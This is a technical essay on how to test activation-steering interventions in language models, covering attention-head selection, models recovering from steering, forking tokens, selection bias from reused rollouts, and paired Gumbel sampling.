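When a behaviour is spread over a text, researchers can choose a part of the network to steer instead of a position in the response. In *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026) choose *attention heads*, the units that carry information between token positions.

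They start with pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as "Talk in prose. What is time?" and "Talk in verse. What is time?", and have the model answer both. They then run the prose prompt again, but replace the output of one attention head with its output from the verse prompt. For head $Z$, the score is

$$\ln P_Z(\text{verse response}) - \ln P_Z(\text{prose response})$$

where both probabilities are for the complete response, given the prose prompt and the replaced head. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues repeat this for every head over 50 pairs of prompts, and steer the heads with the highest scores.

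They tested the method on three models with 10 to 14 billion parameters, trying to make them refuse, flatter the user less or write in verse. When they steered only a few heads, choosing them with this method worked better than choosing them at random or choosing the ones from which a probe could best identify the behaviour. That agrees with the rhyme experiments, where a probe often worked well at a place that the model didn't use.

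The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so small changes to many tokens can outweigh a large change to a decisive one. Raising the probability of each of 100 tokens by 1% of its value adds 1.0 to the total. Raising a single token from 50% to 99% adds only 0.68, even if that token determines whether the response becomes a poem. The total is therefore a good measure for a style that shows in every line, but less suitable for finding what controls a single decisive token. A researcher could still examine the individual terms of the sum to see whether the effect is concentrated in a few tokens.

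Both responses are also fixed texts, so a head might make one particular poem more likely, for example by raising the probability of words it contains, without making the model more likely to write verse. The steering tests are stronger evidence than the ranking because the model writes new responses in them, and another model judges whether those responses are in verse.

### Recovery after a push

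Steering that changes the next few sentences may still fail to change the finished response, because the model can correct itself. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) looked for this self-correction in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*. They asked five models to explain everyday and technical matters while steering them towards unrelated topics at every token. A separate model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, divided each response into attempts wherever the steered model explicitly started again, and scored each attempt from 0 to 100.

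In one case, Llama-3.3-70B was asked to explain how to calculate a probability while a feature for body positions was active. It began with standing, sitting and lying, wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and then gave a mostly sensible explanation. The score rose from 0 to 75. Successful restarts like this occurred in 3.8% of the model's 4,877 steered responses, and in under 1% for each of the four smaller models. Without steering, none of 7,892 responses contained a restart. These figures exclude responses that returned to the topic without announcing it.

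Reading off-topic text is enough to prompt the model to correct itself, even if it doesn't detect the steering. McKenzie and colleagues took the opening text of steered responses that had later recovered and had an unsteered copy of the model continue it. The unsteered copy restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% under steering. About 95% of its restarts improved the response, compared with about half under steering. Continued steering thus made corrections rarer and less successful.

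They also argue that a restart helps the model stay on topic afterwards more than on-topic text alone does. Steered text following a restart scored 54.5 for relevance. When they gave the model an equally long on-topic passage and then steered it, the continuation scored 30.4, and without such a passage it scored 8.7. But the comparison included only restarts that had improved the response (447 of them), while the continuations in the other two groups were not selected in this way. Sampling new continuations from just after each restart would remove that advantage.

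These findings affect how long to steer at a fork. Zur and colleagues kept steering to the end, which gives the model less chance to return to its earlier answer than steering at only one token does. How often the model returns after steering at one token probably depends on the text that the steering produces. Text about body positions plainly doesn't answer a question about probability, which can prompt the model to start again. A response that mistakes "loss" for "profit" still looks like an ordinary solution, so it may contain nothing that prompts a correction.

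## When a test at a forking token is better evidence

Suppose a researcher has one steering vector, one response with a known fork, and only enough compute to test the vector at one position. The fork is an attractive choice because detecting a push there can take about a twentieth as many responses as detecting the same push at a settled position.

The alternative at a fork is also one the model might have chosen without intervention. In the example about 91, the model writes "5" after "Dividing by" in 40% of runs, so a vector that raises this share changes the odds between two continuations the model already produces. An intervention strong enough to force a very unlikely word may only show how the model responds to strange text, which is also the weakness of off-policy edits.

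Tests at other tokens can understate or overstate a vector's effect. The same vector may do nothing one token after the fork, and at the last word it might change the answer but not the reasoning. Testing at a fork doesn't always avoid this second problem. In GPT-3.5's physics response, the fork was the first digit of the stated answer, so a test there would have been a test at the answer token.

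### Objections to unstable positions

At an undecided position, almost any vector can change the outcome, whatever the vector represents. Suppose random vectors typically shift the log-odds of an outcome by 0.5 in either direction, and the tested vector shifts them by 1. At a probability of 50%, a random vector changes the outcome by about 12 percentage points and the tested vector by 23. At 98%, both change it by about one point. Moving the test to the fork makes both effects easier to detect, but the tested vector is still only twice as strong as a random one. More rollouts would measure the 23-point change more precisely, but they wouldn't show whether it is unusual.

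Comparing the tested vector with random ones answers much of this objection. If it is no different from 19 random vectors, it has a 1 in 20 chance of producing the largest shift in the intended direction. Testing many forks also helps, because a random vector will probably favour the intended branch at some forks and the other branch elsewhere. If each of its shifts is 12 points in a random direction, their average over 50 forks will typically be within about 2 points of zero, while a vector that works as intended still averages 23. The shifts may not cancel if every fork is a choice between the same two tokens, such as "yes" and "no", because a random vector can consistently favour one of them.

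Critics can also object that forks are unrepresentative. If 10% of responses contain one, and a vector changes the outcome by 23 points there and by 1 point in the rest, the average effect is only 3.2 points. A fork is also specific to one prefix. Another response to the same prompt will usually be worded differently and may never reach that choice. But when outcomes are split almost evenly, reliably detecting an average change of 3.2 points takes about 3,800 responses per group. A study with a few hundred would probably report no effect, even though the vector has a large effect in one response out of ten.

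The objection that some behaviours have no fork is harder to answer. The professor's hint worked gradually over a whole chain of thought, and fear builds up as more of a text is steered. An experiment that discards responses without a fork supports conclusions only about behaviours that have one. Better controls at the forks can't fix that, so the researcher has to report how many responses had no fork and test those over a longer passage.

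### Large jumps from noise alone

The easiest error to avoid is using the same rollouts both to choose a token and to measure the drop in success there. For example, a response with 200 positions has no fork if the true chance of success is 0.5 at every position. If a researcher samples 30 rollouts at each position, the difference between two neighbouring estimates has a standard error of 0.129. The largest of about 200 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.75 standard deviations above the mean, so the largest apparent drop in this response will be about 0.35. With 100 rollouts per position it would be about 0.19, and with 1,000 about 0.06.

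On average, such a drop runs from 0.675 to 0.325, because noise raises one estimate as much as it lowers the other. The researcher now applies an intervention just after the supposed fork to try to restore the success rate. The intervention does nothing, so half of the new rollouts succeed. But compared with the old estimate of 0.325, it seems to raise the success rate by 17.5 percentage points. That difference is only 1.4 standard errors in one response, but about six when pooled over 20 such responses. If the researcher also samples new rollouts without the intervention, both rates average 0.5 and the apparent effect disappears.

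*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for a similar problem, in which a system measures $K$ candidate changes and keeps the one with the best score. With fresh selection data, the measured gain of the best candidate exceeds its true gain by an average of

$$(1-h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_K$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the measured effects, $h^2$ is the share of their variance that reflects true differences, and $\kappa_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ standard normal draws. In the example, there are no true differences, so $h^2$ is zero and the whole 0.35 is error. If the true changes between positions had a standard deviation of 0.05, the largest measured drop would be about 0.38, and only about 0.05 of it would be real.

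This calculation assumes that true changes follow a normal distribution, but real forks are rarer and larger than that implies. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a study of randomised experiments, finds that the bias is largest when samples are small, measurements are noisy and the options are nearly tied, and small when one option is clearly ahead. A collapse as complete as the one at "Mia" would therefore look much the same with fresh rollouts, but a drop of 0.3 might not.

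In experiments with a fixed number of participants, setting some aside for the final estimate makes that estimate less precise. Researchers who study language models can generate more rollouts instead, as Ko and colleagues did in their delete-or-keep test. Their noise-adjusted threshold doesn't replace these extra rollouts, because the measured drops that pass it are still too large on average.

*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) points out that separate data are sufficient only if the estimates are unbiased. Rollouts give unbiased estimates when they use the same sampling settings as the responses they describe. A probe's forecast of the outcome distribution may be biased, especially on activations that steering has changed. A researcher can use a probe to choose positions, but should measure the baseline with rollouts.

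### Setting up a fair test

A test that answers these objections could proceed as follows:

1. Decide in advance how to score the outcome, which rule selects a fork, how to treat a fork in the answer itself, and what to do with responses that have no fork.
2. Sample responses to prompts from ordinary use, including prompts on which the model is usually certain. Search them for forks with one set of rollouts, and don't use those rollouts again.
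3. In each response with a fork, add three comparison positions: a random one, one with similar entropy, and a customary one such as the last prompt token.
4. At every position, sample new rollouts without an intervention, with the vector, and with random vectors of equal length.
5. Report the changes in both probability and log-odds, the quality of the text, and the share of all responses that contained a fork.

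The position with similar entropy is the most informative comparison, because it is too easy for steering at a forking token to have more effect than steering at a random position. In the example about 91, the choice between "so" and "hence" matches the one between "7" and "5" in entropy and in the chance of "no" beforehand. If a vector changes the outcome at "7" but not at "so", the difference can't come from uncertainty about the next token or from how open the outcome was. This works only if steering stops after the same number of tokens at each position, because a run that steers from "so" to the end also steers the choice of "7".

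*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* reports that a model tolerates much stronger steering at the last prompt token than at every token, so comparing these customary positions with a forking token requires a choice about strength. Using the same strength for each tests the effect of position alone, while tuning the strength separately shows how much steering can achieve at each position. The two comparisons can rank the positions differently, so a report should say which it used. Any tuning should use separate responses, because otherwise it adds another source of selection bias.

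Researchers should also print the token that each intervention acts on. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) found that the released code of CausalGym, a benchmark for interventions on language models, swapped the token positions of the two sentences in each pair. This made no difference on ten tasks, where the positions coincide. On the other 19, the code read the wrong token in 12% to 100% of training pairs. The published scores of a simple difference-of-means method were about equal to those of the benchmark's "vanilla" intervention on the ten unaffected tasks, but only 54% to 71% as high on the other 19. An error of one token could be just as serious at a fork.

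Random vectors of equal length are a minimum control, and they may be too easy to beat because a random direction may hardly change the next-token probabilities. *Neural FOXP2* (2026), which steers models towards a particular language, therefore tunes its control perturbations until they cause the same average change in entropy or the same average KL divergence as the real intervention. At a fork with two likely tokens, such a control will almost always favour one or the other. About half of these controls may therefore have the intended effect at any one fork, which is another reason to average over many forks.

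An effect can also depend on the kind of intervention. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) studies a chess model that reasons in four activation vectors instead of written text. The experiments replace these vectors with an average vector or with random vectors of the same length, or remove the four positions. If an effect appears under only one of these changes, it may be a side effect of that change. The equivalent at a fork would be to steer the activation in one test, replace the token in another, and check whether both lead to the same outcome.

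*Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) warns that strong steering often produces nonsense, which an AI judge may score as the target behaviour, for example by counting it as hallucination. Researchers should report unreadable answers separately, even when the answer format is clear. If steering lowers the share of "yes" from 50% to 30%, leaves "no" at 50% and makes 20% of responses unreadable, it has damaged the model's output without making "no" more likely.

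Good text, however, may only mean that the intervention did very little. In the equal-budget tests by Eshraghi and colleagues, the AI judge GPT-5 mini preferred text steered at a few high-entropy tokens to unsteered text in 58.6% of comparisons, the highest figure for any method. But steering at these tokens also had one of the weakest effects on toxicity at that budget. The researchers attribute the good rating to weak intervention rather than effective control.

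Anyone with enough compute to search for forks can also run the whole test, because the search takes most of the compute. With 50 responses of 200 tokens each, searching with 30 rollouts per position takes 300,000 rollouts. Testing four positions per response, one of each type, under 21 conditions (no intervention, the vector and 19 random vectors) with 20 rollouts each adds 84,000. That gives 1,000 rollouts per condition and type of position, enough to estimate a change near an even split with a standard error of about 2 percentage points.

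### Published standards

Standards for evaluating steering in free generation focus on the behaviour and how to measure it, not on the token position. *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2024) sets out four requirements for an evaluation. It should use open-ended generation, account for the model's token probabilities, allow comparison between behaviours and include an informative baseline.

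Their examples show why the first two matter. They steered Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat to be corrigible, meaning willing to accept changes to itself. When the prompt offered two options, the model agreed to adopt a more formal tone. Asked the same question without options, it replied that it couldn't change its tone without authorisation. A test at the answer letter would have suggested that the steering worked, but the effect didn't carry over to ordinary text.

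In another example, they steered the model towards short-term thinking and asked whether it wanted a car now or a better one in a year. The prompt ended with "As a farsighted individual, I would prefer the". Under steering, "latter" and "immediate" each had a probability of 39%. The model wrote "latter", so the output alone suggested that steering had failed. Without steering, "immediate" wasn't among the ten most probable tokens, so its probability was at most 0.4%. Steering had therefore raised its log-odds by at least 5 and created a fork that the unsteered model didn't have. A fork that exists only under steering doesn't show that the model was undecided beforehand, so the search for forks has to use unsteered rollouts.

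The evaluation that Pres and colleagues propose doesn't fully meet their own first requirement. It measures how steering changes the probability of fixed texts written by GPT-4, which they acknowledge may not match what Llama would write. It still revealed weaknesses that other tests had missed. For example, the corrigibility vector slightly lowered the average likelihood of corrigible texts.

Later benchmarks cover more behaviours. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) introduces SteerEval, partly because an earlier benchmark, AxBench, used prompts that weren't tailored to the concept being steered. SteerEval groups behaviours by domain and defines each at three levels of detail. These levels describe what the model should do, but not where in a response to apply the steering.

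No published study appears to run the full comparison described above. Eshraghi and colleagues come closest on controls, but they don't use rollouts to find forks. Zur and colleagues use rollouts to find forks, but in only four responses and without random vectors as a control.

### Replaying the same random draws

Steered and unsteered rollouts differ partly because they draw different random tokens. Researchers can remove much of this difference by giving both runs the same random numbers. The method relies on a way of sampling called the Gumbel-max trick. For each token $i$ in the vocabulary, the program draws a random number $g_{t,i}$ from a Gumbel distribution, adds it to the token's score and picks the token with the highest total:

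$$x_t=\arg\max_i\left(\frac{z_{t,i}}{T}+g_{t,i}\right)$$

This produces each token with exactly the probability that softmax gives it. All the randomness is in the numbers $g_{t,i}$, so a program can save them, apply an intervention and generate the response again with the same numbers. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) uses this to work out what a particular response would have looked like if the model had been different. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) applies a similar method to student writing, reusing the saved numbers after changing the target score in the prompt.

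In the example about 91, a push of 1 raises the probability of "7" from 60% to 80%. When both runs in a pair use the same random numbers, the push switches "5" to "7" in 20% of pairs and never switches "7" to "5". In the other 80%, both runs write the same token, and if the push affects only that choice, the rest of the text and the answer are also the same. Only the pairs that switch contribute to the measured difference. The variance of the difference per pair is about 0.13 if the runs that switch are otherwise independent, compared with about 0.39 for two independent groups, so the researcher needs only about a third as many rollouts for the same precision.

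The general formula comes from Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, who compare different models in this way. If $R$ and $R'$ are the scores of two paired responses,

$$\operatorname{Var}(R-R')_{\text{independent}}=\operatorname{Var}(R-R')_{\text{paired}}+2\operatorname{Cov}(R,R')_{\text{paired}}$$

Pairing helps whenever the two runs tend to succeed and fail together. On three benchmarks, it reduced the number of samples needed by up to 75%. It changes which responses are compared with each other while leaving each model's success rate the same. Corvelo Benz and colleagues expect it to help most when the models are similar, so it should work well for comparing a model with a lightly steered version of itself.

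The advantage shrinks as the texts diverge, because the same random numbers then apply to different prefixes. Divergence also complicates measures of side effects. Ravfogel and colleagues generated short continuations of 500 Wikipedia openings, then regenerated them with edited models using the same random numbers. An edit that changed the Louvre's location from Paris to Rome altered about 10% to 15% of these mostly unrelated texts by edit distance, and the other interventions altered more. But a single early change can alter everything after it, so this figure mixes how often the intervention changes a token with how far the text drifts afterwards. Recording where each pair first differs would separate the two. It would also show whether a steering vector takes effect at the fork or had already changed an earlier word.

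Replay can also work for existing text whose random numbers nobody saved. The program draws new random numbers that give each token in the text the highest total at its position, then uses them with the steered model.

Such a replay tests something narrower than fresh rollouts do. Among the responses that originally contained "5", about half switch to "7" when replayed with the push and the original random numbers. With new random numbers, 80% of rollouts from the same prefix contain "7". *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) notes that replay always favours the observed token. Both figures are correct, but they measure different effects and shouldn't be compared directly.

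How an intervention would have changed one particular response also depends on how the sampler uses randomness. Suppose tokens A, B and C have probabilities of 30%, 30% and 40%, and an intervention raises A to 50%, so B and C fall to about 21% and 29%. One kind of sampler divides the range from 0 to 1 into intervals for A, B and C, in that order, then draws a random number and picks the token whose interval contains it. If the number is 0.65, this sampler picks C before the intervention and B after it, even though B has become less likely. The Gumbel method never switches from C to B here when its random numbers stay the same, because B hasn't become more likely relative to C. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) describes this property as counterfactual stability. Both samplers produce the same average rates, so the choice between them matters only for claims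 about individual responses.

Pairing doesn't make it safe to reuse the rollouts that selected the position. If an intervention has no effect, replaying those rollouts reproduces them exactly and correctly shows no difference. But if it changes only the wording, the unsteered group keeps its success rate of 0.325, which was low by chance, while the steered group returns to about 0.5, again producing a false gain of 17.5 points. The test needs new random numbers, shared by the two groups.

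### Three claims that need different tests

A fair test at forks supports the claim that an intervention can change an outcome that is still undecided. The claim applies to the kinds of fork the selection rule finds, in the kinds of response the researcher sampled. It can be true even if the fork is atypical and the intervention fails elsewhere.

To claim that an intervention changes average behaviour in ordinary use, a researcher has to generate whole responses to a representative set of prompts. The intervention must follow a rule that can be applied during generation, without relying on where later rollouts would place the fork. Steering every token meets this requirement, as does Eshraghi and colleagues' coin flip at each token. Steering at forks found by rollouts also meets it, but only if the compute for the rollouts is counted as part of the method.

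Neither test is enough to support a claim about the mechanism the model itself uses. All runs share the same activations at a fork, so the activations can explain why the odds were 60 to 40, but not why one run wrote "7" and another wrote "5".

Testing such an explanation requires something that changes the odds naturally. For example, a remark in the prompt about multiples of 7 might raise the probability of "7" from 60% to 90%. If a vector represents the information responsible for this increase, adding only the change along that vector to the run without the remark should raise the probability to about 90%. Removing only that change from the run with the remark should lower it to about 60%. A large steering effect without these results would show that the vector can control the choice, but not that the model normally uses it.

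In *The Direction of Ignorance*, Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026) found a direction in a language model's final activations that represents how common each token is in training text. Weakening the activation along this direction makes common tokens, such as commas, less likely. When they did this at every token Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct generated on 1,536 GSM8K problems, using greedy decoding, accuracy rose from 87.7% to 89.4%.

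Their fork examples show how this might help. In one problem, a boy invites four friends to his birthday party, and the children share 75 cookies. After "There are 4 friends", the unmodified model writes a comma, divides the cookies among four children and answers 18. When the common-token direction is weakened, it writes "invited" instead of the comma, counts the boy and correctly answers 15. "Invited" already had a probability of about 16% in the unmodified model. In two other problems, the responses also diverge at a single word, and the modified model gets the right answer.

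Liu and colleagues call these examples illustrative and say they aren't a causal mediation analysis, which would test whether the effect passes through that word. The caution is justified. Any two different greedy responses must have a first token at which they differ. Greedy decoding also turns any change in the top-ranked token into a complete change of text, even if the new top token's probability has risen by only a few points. And the intervention continues after "invited", so later tokens could account for part of the correction.

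A mediation test would separate the word's effect from that of the rest of the intervention. The researchers could force "invited" into the unmodified model's response, then force the comma while leaving the intervention on everywhere else, and sample rollouts in both cases. If the first change recovers most of the improvement and the second removes it, the effect depends mainly on that choice of token. They would need to do this for all the problems on which correctness changed, including the 66 answers the intervention corrected and the 39 it broke, not just three successes.

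The evidence for an average benefit comes from ordinary generation, but it also has a selection problem. Liu and colleagues tried several strengths on nine models and reported the best result for each. All nine were positive, which is likely even without a real effect, because the highest of several noisy scores will usually beat the baseline. Only two were statistically significant, with $p$-values of 0.011 and 0.0034. A simple correction for testing nine models requires a value below 0.0056, so only one remains significant, and this correction doesn't account for choosing the best strength. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the results afterwards and didn't adjust for this.

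The random control may also be too weak. According to the appendix, it rescales the activation's component along one random direction by the same factor. In most of the models measured, that component is much smaller than the component along the common-token direction, so the same factor produces a smaller change. This could explain why the random control stayed within noise of the unmodified model in all nine cases. A control that moved the activation by an equal distance in many random directions would better test whether the common-token direction is special.
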